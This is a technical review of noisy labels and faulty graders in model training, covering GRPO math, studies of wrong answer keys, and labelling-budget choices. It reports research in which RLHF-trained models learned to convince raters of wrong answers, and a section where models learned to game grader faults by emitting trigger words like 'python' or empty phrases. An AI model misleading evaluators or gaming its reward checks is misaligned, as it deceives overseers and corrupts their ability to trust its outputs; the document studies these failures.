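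Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback can raise approval without improving the answers. They asked people to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems within a few minutes, then compared the verdicts with the correct ones. After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. People with more time to check might have caught more of the errors.

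An error rate measured before training may therefore understate how often raters misjudge the trained model's outputs. Suppose raters accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which gives J = 0.4. If the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing and raters now accept 60% of them, J falls to 0.2 and the noise factor for new labels roughly quadruples, even with the same raters. Teams that collect labels in several rounds should have experts re-check a fresh sample of the latest model's answers each round and compare the experts' verdicts with the raters' approval.

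## Reinforcement learning from faulty graders and answer keys

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses programs and answer keys that are sometimes wrong too, and researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. Some reported in 2025 that language models improved greatly with answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, while others reported in 2026 that every level of noise lowered accuracy. They disagree partly because they compare different kinds of error. Flipping marks at random affects training differently from rewarding the same wrong answer every time.

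### How GRPO learns from marks

The most common training method for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which in effect grades answers on a curve. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
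4. Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the grader accepts two answers out of eight. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

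### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Rad and colleagues worked out in January 2026 what random marking errors do to this process. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. A grader with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR then accepts a share q of all the answers:

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − Jp

In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A right answer has an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and a wrong one (FPR − q)/σ. The difference between them is J/σ, and it drives the change in p:

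rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because a group of nearly identical answers offers few comparisons, and once because a probability close to 0 or 1 is hard to shift.

J is the only part of the formula that can change sign. Wrong answers become rarer until they disappear if J is positive, and more common until the model is almost always wrong if J is negative. At J = 0, p only drifts by chance. When the grader flips each mark with the same probability e, J is 1 − 2e, which reaches zero at the information limit of 50%.

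### Two graders compared

The two mathematics graders from the first section show how J affects speed. The rule-based checker (J = 0.90) makes errors only by rejecting right answers, while the language model (J = 0.50) also accepts a third of the wrong ones.

On a problem that the model gets wrong half the time, J/σ is 2.00 for a perfect grader, 1.80 for the rule-based checker and 1.02 for the language model. Training with the language model's marks is therefore about half as fast as with perfect ones. This matches Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. The same calculation for easier and harder problems gives different ratios:

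| Share of the model's answers that are wrong | Speed with the rule-based checker (perfect grader = 100%) | Speed with the language model (perfect grader = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 31% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 10% | 68% | 37% |
| 1% | 28% | 13% |

Accepting wrong answers does the most harm on hard problems. When 90% of answers are wrong, 78% of the answers that the language-model grader accepts are wrong. Rejecting right answers matters more once the model being trained is nearly always right, because most rejections are then mistakes.

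### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They judged each solution with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They trained for 1,410 steps with eight solutions per problem, repeated each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of those problems on the first attempt.

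| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The formula also explains why the two graders with J = 0.3 had different effects. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, training runs at 52% of full speed if the grader's only errors are rejecting right solutions, but at 23% if its only errors are accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their predictions for late in training, but those predictions favour the grader that never rejects right solutions, which did worse here.

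Accuracy collapsed much faster at J = −0.1 than the formula predicts. Because −0.1 is closer to zero than 0.3, it should have lowered accuracy more slowly than J = 0.3 raised it. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have started writing solutions that exceeded the length limit. The software gave these solutions a reward of zero, which could have pushed J even lower.

### When noise changes only the speed

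Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J mainly changes how fast a model learns, and not where it ends up. This conclusion depends on several conditions:

- The grader's errors are random and their rates stay fixed. They can't depend on what the answer contains.
- The model sometimes gets the problem right. If p is exactly 1, there are no right answers to reinforce.
- Each adjustment is small, so that chance differences between groups average out.
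- Training has no KL penalty, a term that pulls the model back towards its starting version. With one, p settles where the pull balances the reward, and that point depends on J.
- Training continues for long enough.

The last condition is hard to meet. With a perfect grader, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the grader rejects any right answers at random, the share falls in proportion to 1/t. Reducing errors from 1% to 0.1% then takes ten times as many steps in total, compared with about three times as many for a perfect grader. A run with a fixed number of steps will therefore end at a lower accuracy, whatever accuracy it would reach in theory with unlimited training. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their own runs were too short to establish where training would end up.

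Other experiments with random flips have given mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study used a fixed number of epochs and a KL penalty, so it didn't meet the conditions. It also lacked the usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring this limit recovered about 6 points.

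In another study, by Plesner and colleagues, flipping 10% of individual marks lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, but flipping all the marks in up to 15% of groups lowered them by less than 2. One likely reason is that the model normally learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers. Flipping one mark gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, so training reinforces a random wrong answer, while flipping all eight leaves every advantage at zero.

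### Large gains from wrong rewards

The dispute began with two papers from 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, completely random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Training on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong raised it by up to 24 points. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

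In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50% it didn't learn, as expected at J = 0. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, where J is still 0.4.

The Qwen model's 67-point rise may overstate how much mathematics it learned. Its starting score of below 5% suggests that it often failed to give answers in the expected format, and even noisy rewards can teach a model to use the right format.

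### Zhu and Kang's re-checked answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked whether the supposedly wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' data were wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software failed to recognise the right answer written in a different notation.

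Zhu and Kang then screened the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, a program compared them with the supposedly wrong keys, and a second model judged whether differently written answers were equivalent. They removed the 16.4% of keys that matched a valid answer, which left 12,769 problems. If the true share of correct keys had been 16.4%, a sample of 20 keys would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time, so some correct keys may have survived the screening. However, Zhu and Kang checked 100 of the final judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

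Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO on the remaining wrong keys, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct keys, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box. It was more accurate than the untrained model on the first attempt, but when both had several attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower.

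Random keys, such as an arbitrary number from 1 to 1,000, did much more damage and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. A model will rarely match an arbitrary number, so most groups of answers get identical marks and the model learns nothing from them. When one answer out of 16 does match by coincidence, its advantage is +3.87, and training strongly reinforces it. This may explain the drop in accuracy, though Zhu and Kang didn't test it.

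They also mixed correct and wrong keys in different proportions. The average score loss grew from 1.5 points at 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points at 100%, and no level in between was harmless. The steady decline is stronger evidence of harm than the loss at 10%, which is no bigger than the standard error of a single score on MATH-500.

When half the answer keys were wrong, five alternative training methods all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct keys. One of them, a correction by Cai and colleagues that uses the noise rate, didn't help even when Zhu and Kang supplied the exact rate.

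### Rahman and colleagues' more tolerant models

A month later, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported much greater tolerance of wrong answer keys in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Each wrong key was the model's most frequent wrong answer to that problem.

When up to 30% of the answer keys were wrong, accuracy in most settings stayed close to what it was with correct keys. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. Once half the keys were wrong, Qwen models did worse on graph puzzles, and Llama did worse on mathematics and science.

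### Flipped marks and fixed wrong keys

Random flips and wrong keys reward different answers. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 14, and a model writes eight answers, of which three are 14, two are 12 and three are other wrong numbers. The table shows each answer's advantage under a correct key, when every mark is flipped, and under a key that wrongly lists 12.

| Answer | Correct key | All marks flipped | Key says 12 |
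|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (three answers) | +1.29 | −1.29 | −0.58 |
| 12 (two answers) | −0.77 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Other numbers (three answers) | −0.77 | +0.77 | −0.58 |

Flipped marks penalise the right answer more heavily than the wrong key does, but they spread the reward over every wrong answer. The wrong key concentrates the reward on 12 every time the problem comes up. If the flips are random and independent, they benefit a different set of answers each time, and J stays at 1 − 2e throughout.

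On a problem with a wrong key, the grader rejects every right answer and accepts the share f of wrong answers that match the key. J for that problem is therefore −f, or −0.4 in this example. If a share γ of all the keys are wrong, the average J is

average J = 1 − γ(1 + f)

With f at 40%, the average J stays positive until 71% of the keys are wrong, whereas with random flips it reaches zero at 50%, so fixed wrong keys look less harmful at first. But f rises as training makes the rewarded wrong answers more common. As f approaches 1, the share of wrong keys at which the average J reaches zero falls towards 50%, and by then the model has memorised the wrong keys. An average J calculated before training can't show whether this will happen.

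The formula also shows why a few correct keys matter in a set that is supposed to have none. Suppose a tenth of the model's wrong answers match the wrong key. If all the keys are wrong, J is −0.10. If 16.4% of them are right, the average J is 0.164 − 0.836 × 0.1, or about +0.08, which reverses the expected direction of learning.

Lv and colleagues' flips are an intermediate case because each flip applied to every answer to a question. At a 40% flip rate, J is +1 on 60% of the questions and −1 on the rest, so it averages 0.2. The model can still improve if what it learns from the larger group carries over to the smaller one. Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of real graders, which usually follow fixed rules and repeat the same mistake.

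Standard remedies for noisy labels don't transfer easily to wrong answer keys. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a transition matrix, one such remedy, needs a fixed set of classes, but the possible wrong answers to an open-ended problem don't form one.

### Why two studies of wrong keys still differ

Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that a model had produced, and so did Rahman and colleagues, so the difference between flips and wrong keys can't explain the gap between their results. Part of the gap comes from how the teams described what they found. If the losses in Zhu and Kang's experiment grew linearly with the share of wrong keys, the loss at 30% would be about 3 points. One team could reasonably call that a measurable loss, and another could call it close to the result with correct keys.

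The training settings also differed. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate five times as high as Rahman and colleagues did, which may have made the model fit the wrong keys faster. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model was able to find a right answer to every problem. And if 16.4% of the keys they counted as wrong were in fact valid, as in Shao and colleagues' data, a stated noise rate of 70% would be about 59%. Nobody has run both sets of keys with the same settings, so we don't know how much each factor contributed.

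### What pretraining contributes

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen and Llama mainly to pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included an extra trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematics. When they trained a small Qwen2.5-Math model on just eight mathematics problems with correct keys, its reward climbed for about 300 steps before levelling off, and its accuracy on new problems rose too. Llama's reward levelled off after 55 steps, with much smaller gains. Many of Llama's right answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests it was memorising answers instead of learning to solve the problems.

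They tested this explanation by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. This model improved even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong, while the standard chat version didn't. Training on the written reasoning alone wasn't enough at this noise level. The result is good evidence that the difference doesn't come from anything fixed in the Llama family, although it covers only one small model and one subject.

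Pretraining may also explain the gains from random rewards. Correct keys hidden among the wrong ones can't account for them, because random rewards don't use an answer key at all. Researchers have offered several competing explanations:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted ones quickly caused a collapse.
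- Shao and colleagues suggest that the limit on update size favours whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it solve problems.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that this limit mainly changes how varied the model's answers are under random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its gains also appeared in models outside the Qwen family, which is hard to explain by Qwen's exposure to one benchmark.

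The latest work supports the view that the starting model matters a lot. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced problems with meaningless strings of tokens and rewarded the models' answers by coin toss. Adding the instruction to solve a maths problem sharply changed the results after 500 steps for OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this to useful habits that the instruction brings out and some random updates then strengthen. Random rewards can therefore improve a test score without indicating which answers are right.

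These explanations can all be partly true, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Error tolerance measured on Qwen models in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about other models or subjects.

### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people, using BIRD, a Text2SQL dataset that pairs questions in ordinary English with SQL database queries. They drew 600 training items at random. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

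They then trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on a separate part of BIRD that another organisation, Arcwise, had already corrected. Training on the originals gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected versions, depending on the model. Cai and colleagues' correction method didn't consistently help, and models that used it on the originals were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

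This is the most relevant result for a team that relies on human answer keys, because the errors are real and they lowered the larger models' performance too. It doesn't show how the damage depends on the noise rate, since there were only two versions of the data. The noise in the rewards was probably below 62%, because the grader compared the results of running the two queries, and a faulty query can return the right result on a particular database.

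### Errors that a model learns to trigger

A grader can also ruin training when J never falls below zero. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained models on sums with several decimal numbers, using a grader that was perfect except for one built-in fault. One version accepted any answer containing the word "python". Few answers did at first, so J was close to 1. But including the word always earned a reward, which made it more reliable than trying to solve the sum. The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a faultless grader.

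When the grader rewarded answers for including the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model could still work out the answer after writing the word, but once almost every answer earned a reward, it had nothing more to learn from. When the grader rejected right answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a faultless grader.

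The error here depends on what the answer contains, which breaks the first condition behind Rad and colleagues' result. Real graders can make this kind of error too. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that accepted empty phrases such as "Thought Process:" as correct answers. After a model was trained with this grader, 94% of its outputs consisted of that phrase.

A grader can also become less reliable because the answers get better. Gupta and Joshi describe a test outside reinforcement learning in which the share of wrong answers that a grader rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. If the grader accepted 90% of right answers throughout, its J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

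### What training reward can and cannot reveal

Training reward measures in-sample accuracy against the given labels, so it can be high even when those labels are wrong. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average reward was 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones. The wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give, so they were easier to match.

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same at every noise rate. A model that solved every problem would earn a reward on only 1 − γ of them, or 30% when 70% of the keys are wrong (ignoring wrong keys that happen to be valid). Any reward above that level must come from matching wrong keys. Qwen's reward fell as the noise rose, as we would expect if the model were learning to solve the problems.

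Rahman and colleagues advise that more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help once training reward has levelled off and accuracy on new problems is flat. A rising reward is weak evidence of improvement unless the model is also tested on held-out problems with re-checked answer keys, because reward also rises when a model memorises wrong keys or exploits a fault in the grader.

For a real training run, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the grader's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. They also recommend comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, tested on problems newer than the model. If a noisy answer key raises accuracy by 20 points and a format reward raises it by 18, the key has contributed only about two points.

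## Choosing between more labels, repeated labels and better labellers

Once a team knows its raters' error rate, it can spend the rest of its budget on labelling new items, asking more raters to label the items it already has, or hiring experts. The best choice depends more on the cost of obtaining each unlabelled item, and on whether raters make the same mistakes, than on the price of a label.

### A majority of three at 30% error

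Suppose raters label two-class items, and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three is wrong when all three err or when exactly two do:

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216

Taking the majority vote of three labels per item lowers the error rate from 30% to 21.6%, but triples the number of labels. The noise factor lets the team compare the two options, since an item with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² clean labels. An item with one label is worth 0.16 clean labels, and an item with three labels is worth 0.32. If new items are free, the team can label three different items once each, which together are worth 0.48, so single labels are the better choice.

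Now suppose that obtaining an item costs as much as c labels. An item with one label then costs c + 1 and an item with three votes costs c + 3. They give equal value for money when

0.16/(c + 1) = 0.323/(c + 3)

which gives c = 0.97. Three votes therefore break even when an item costs about as much as a label. If the item is a medical scan that costs as much as ten labels, three votes give about 70% more value for money than one.

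| Error rate of one rater | Error rate of a majority of three | Value of an item with one label | Value of an item with three votes | Item cost at which they break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.0 label |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |

By this measure, three votes are never worth more than 2.25 single labels, so single labels are the better choice at every error rate when items are free. Asking the third rater only when the first two disagree makes voting cheaper. At 30% error, they disagree 42% of the time, so the average item needs 2.42 labels, and the break-even cost of an item falls to about 0.4 times the cost of a label.

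The same calculation gives the most worth paying for an expert. An expert who is wrong 5% of the time produces labels worth 0.81 each, five times as much as those of a rater who is wrong 30% of the time. If items are free, the expert is worth up to five times the rater's price. If an item costs as much as a rater's label, the limit rises to about nine times, because the expert needs fewer items to produce the same value.

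### Votes among raters who share a mistake

Suppose instead that all the raters misjudge the same fifth of the items and are wrong at random on 12.5% of the rest. Each is still wrong 30% of the time. A majority of three is now wrong 23.4% of the time, which is almost as good as before, but 20 of those 23.4 points come from the shared mistakes, which extra votes can't remove. Voting can even increase the error. If raters are each independently wrong 60% of the time on some kind of item, a majority of three is wrong on 65% of those items.

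The value formula also stops working here, since labelling more items doesn't remove shared mistakes either. The team can detect shared mistakes by comparing how often raters agree with how often they are wrong on trusted items, two numbers it may already have. Raters who are independently wrong 30% of the time agree on 58% of items, while these raters agree on 82.5%. If raters agree much more often than their error rate implies, they probably share mistakes.

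### Using one good rater instead of a vote

Voting is also less useful when one rater is clearly better than the others. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) works out when three raters of unequal ability should vote. If they are wrong 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, their majority is wrong 21.2% of the time, so the best rater alone does slightly better with a third of the labels. Weighting the votes doesn't help either, because the best rater's answer changes the odds by a factor of 4 and the other two together change them by a factor of only 3.5, so the weighted vote always follows the best rater.

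A team can rely on its best labeller only if it knows who that is. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that on news articles labelled by real crowd workers, methods that had several people label a chosen item tended to beat those that relied on one supposedly best labeller.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, showed how to estimate each worker's reliability without repeated labels. Their method works like the Dawid-Skene procedure, except that it uses a model trained on the raw labels to guess the true ones. It then retrains the model with each possible label weighted by its estimated probability.

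Suppose the first model is right 80% of the time on a two-class task. If their errors are unrelated, a worker who is right 90% of the time will agree with the model on 74% of items, while one who guesses at random will agree on 50%. A hundred labels per worker are usually enough to tell the two apart. The comparison fails if the model has memorised the workers' labels, because its predictions will then match every worker's labels, including the guesser's.

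Khetan and colleagues tested the method on photographs with simulated workers and on a dataset with real crowd labels. When items were free and the number of labels was fixed, labelling as many items as possible, once each, gave the best results. Their theory supports this only when workers' quality is above a threshold. Like the Dawid-Skene model, the method is weak when most workers make the same mistake.

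### Why repeated labels sometimes win with free items

Ipeirotis and colleagues found cases where repeating labels worked better than labelling more items, even though extra items were free. They trained decision trees on eight two-class datasets with random errors added to the labels, and measured performance by AUC. On the mushroom data, with 40% of labels wrong, putting ten labels on each mushroom gave better results than spreading the same number of labels over ten times as many mushrooms. The value formula predicts the opposite, because a majority vote of ten labels lowers the error rate to about 27%, which makes the ten labels worth only about 5.4 single labels.

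This is probably because decision trees memorise easily. The formula assumes a model that averages out random errors, but an unrestricted tree can fit a separate rule to each wrong label. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, tested this idea on simulated data with 500 labels and workers who were right 75% of the time. Logistic regression and support vector machines, which in their basic form draw a straight boundary, did best with single labels. Decision trees, random forests and nearest neighbours did better with repeated labels. Repeated labels became more useful to logistic regression as the number of input features grew, since more features make it more flexible.

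They found two other conditions, one of which is the size of the budget. With a decision tree and workers who were right 75% of the time, repeated labels worked better up to a budget of about 60,000 labels, and single labels worked better beyond that. With workers who were right only 55% of the time, the change came at about 4,000 labels.

The benefit of repeated labels also depends on the workers' accuracy. Repeated labels helped most when workers were right roughly 65–75% of the time. Excellent workers make few errors to correct. With very poor workers, a few votes barely improve accuracy. If three workers are each right 55% of the time, their majority vote is right only 57.5% of the time.

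In tests of logistic regression on 12 real datasets, with simulated errors and workers at 55% accuracy, relabelling helped only on the five datasets with 100 or more features. All of these results come from workers who had the same error rate and made errors independently. Ipeirotis and colleagues also assumed independent errors, and listed correlated errors among the things they still had to test.

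Evidence from real votes also favours spreading labels out. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much extra votes improved predictions on three collections of emotion labels. The second extra vote on an item improved predictions only 32–38% as much as the first. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading the budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, significantly so at 14, although according to the paper this may not hold for other projects.

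### Relabelling only the suspicious items

A team can use different labelling policies for different items. Ipeirotis and colleagues found that requesting more votes wherever raters disagree did worse in the long run than giving every item the same number of votes. With raters who are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 positive and 400 negative votes is almost certainly positive, but this policy keeps requesting labels for it because the votes are split. The policy also leaves an item mislabelled if it has three matching wrong votes, because it requests no more labels when raters agree.

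A better measure is the probability that the majority is wrong, given the vote counts. Their formula gives 31% for two votes against one, 6% for three against none, and practically zero for 600 against 400. They combined this probability with the uncertainty of a group of models trained on the same noisy labels, because wrong labels tend to make a model uncertain about nearby items. With 40% of labels wrong, the average AUC over the eight datasets was 0.770 when every item got the same number of votes, 0.789 when the vote counts determined which items to relabel, and 0.823 when the vote counts and the models' uncertainty were used together.

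Chen and colleagues compared relabelling with automatic cleaning in *Clean or Annotate*. They gave every method a budget of 12,000 labels and tested it on four language tasks. For relabelling, they labelled 10,000 items once each, trained a model, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 items with the largest loss. For the automatic methods, they labelled 12,000 items once each and tried to correct for errors during training. The most successful automatic method learned a transition matrix along with the model. The table shows average scores over the models tested.

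| How the labels were spent | Offensive language | Sentence inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 items, majority of three | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 12,000 items, learned transition matrix | 81.8 | 59.2 | 61.1 | Not applicable |
| 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabelled | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |
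| 12,000 items with agreed labels (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 30.1 |

The majority vote came last on every task with every model. The evidence that relabelling beats single labels is weaker, because the lead of 0.1 to 0.7 points is mostly within the variation between random seeds. Even agreed labels for all 12,000 items would have added only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so there was little to gain from any kind of cleaning. The agreed labels came from the same pool of people, so the experiment can't show whether relabelling by experts would have gained more.

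The choice of which items to relabel had a clearer effect. When Chen and colleagues relabelled 1,000 random items instead of those with the largest loss, scores were 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on all four tasks. On the sentiment task, 57% of the items with the largest loss had a label that differed from the agreed one. They also varied how they split the budget on that task, and got the best result from labelling 8,000 items once and relabelling 2,000 of them, which puts a third of the budget into relabelling.

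*ACT as Human* (2025) suggests using a language model's measured error rate to set the number of human checks when the model does the first round of labelling. If the model mislabels 15% of items, people would check at least 15% of all items. The paper recommends checking more than this minimum because the program that picks suspicious items misses some errors. Checking an extra 10% almost closed the remaining performance gap on four of six datasets.

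The work of labelling preference data can be divided in a similar way. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, people fully verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents each, and automatic methods selected tens of millions more. The paper attributes most of the gain in performance to the human part. Because a language model can write new pairs of answers for very little money, it is usually better to label more pairs once each than to collect several votes on the same pair.

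### When cheap labels start to hurt

A team with some expert labels also has to decide whether to keep its cheap ones. Xu, James and Ryu (2026) tested this on three collections of medical images in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. They took cheap labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, combined them with different numbers of expert labels, and trained image networks on the mixture. The last column of the table shows the results with 50,000 cheap labels added for the tissue images and 5,000 for the others.

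| Images | Expert labels | AUC, expert labels only | AUC, cheap labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue | 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |
| Skin lesions | 20 | 0.568 | 0.602 |
| Skin lesions | 50 | 0.622 | 0.599 |
| Skin lesions | 500 | 0.812 | 0.672 |
| Chest X-rays | 250 | 0.591 | 0.622 |
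| Chest X-rays | 500 | 0.641 | 0.626 |
| Chest X-rays | 5,000 | 0.746 | 0.671 |

The cheap labels stopped helping once there were about 100 expert labels for tissue images, between 20 and 50 for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for X-rays. Larger networks didn't raise the best AUC on the tissue images. With at most 50 expert labels, it stayed between 0.841 and 0.865 for six networks with 8 million to 89 million parameters.

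Systematic error explains most of this. BiomedCLIP was wrong on 27.2% of the tissue images. When Xu and colleagues replaced its labels with correct ones flipped at random at the same rate, adding these to 1,000 expert labels still raised AUC from 0.936 to 0.958. The mixture also gave each cheap label the same weight as an expert one, so 50,000 cheap labels could easily outweigh 100 expert labels. Two noise-resistant training methods reduced the damage, but neither moved the crossover. The researchers didn't try training on the cheap labels first and the expert labels afterwards, an order that worked well for Nanda and colleagues' toxicity labels.

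Xu and colleagues turn the result into a rule:

1. Train a model on the expert labels alone and measure its AUC on expert-labelled images held out from training.
2. Train the same model on very few expert labels and as many cheap ones as possible, and measure it on the same images.
3. Add the cheap labels only if the second model scores higher.

The rule predicted the right direction in 39 of 42 comparisons, including all 30 in which the effect was statistically clear. These figures slightly overstate the rule's accuracy, because at the smallest number of expert labels the second model is also the model whose result the rule has to predict.

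The first version of *From Theory to Decision Rule* described the rule as usable with 10–20 expert labels, and the current version gives 10–50. The lower end is optimistic, because with 10 or 20 expert labels on the skin images, up to one run in three gave the opposite advice. From 50 upwards, all the runs agreed. By a standard approximation, an AUC of about 0.7 measured on ten positive and ten negative images has a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than most of the differences in the table. Xu and colleagues also give a cautious version of the rule that adds cheap labels only when the two confidence intervals don't overlap. It recommended them in 11 of the 42 comparisons and was right each time.

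Another reason for caution is that the rule's recommendation can depend on how well one model, trained on expert labels alone, happened to train. A separate test of reworded instructions to BiomedCLIP also included the original wording. With that wording and 100 expert labels, the cheap labels raised AUC on skin lesions by 0.053, whereas they lowered it by 0.051 in the main experiment. The model trained on expert labels alone had scored about 0.53 in the separate test and 0.66 in the main experiment.

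The average can also hide large differences between classes. For several X-ray findings, cheap labels still helped at 1,000 expert labels or more. For "no finding", the label for healthy patients, they did harm even at 50, because the researchers had used BiomedCLIP's score for abnormality as the label for every class. The crossovers were measured with one kind of automatic labeller and won't carry over to crowd workers, but a team can run the same comparison on any source of cheap labels.

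### A decision procedure

The order of these steps matters, because the early ones are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Have experts label a random sample of about 500 items without seeing the raters' answers, and keep those items out of training. Teams that rely on easy planted items or on agreement between raters tend to underestimate the error rate.

2. Sort the errors by class and by kind of item. If raters are wrong more than half the time on some kind, buy expert labels for that kind or explain the distinction to the raters. Extra votes and extra items from the same raters would reinforce the mistake. A low overall error rate is no reason to skip this step, and neither is high agreement. If Youden's J is zero or below everywhere, stop using these labels.

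3. Check the training run. If accuracy on the trusted items peaks early and then falls, go back to the best saved model and try a lower learning rate. It is easy to mistake memorisation for a shortage of data and pay for labels that the model didn't need.

4. Train on a quarter, half and all of the labels. If accuracy on the trusted items is still rising, more labels are worth pricing. If it is flat and high enough, stop buying. If it is flat and too low, return to step 2 or try another model. A common error is to score against the raters' labels instead.

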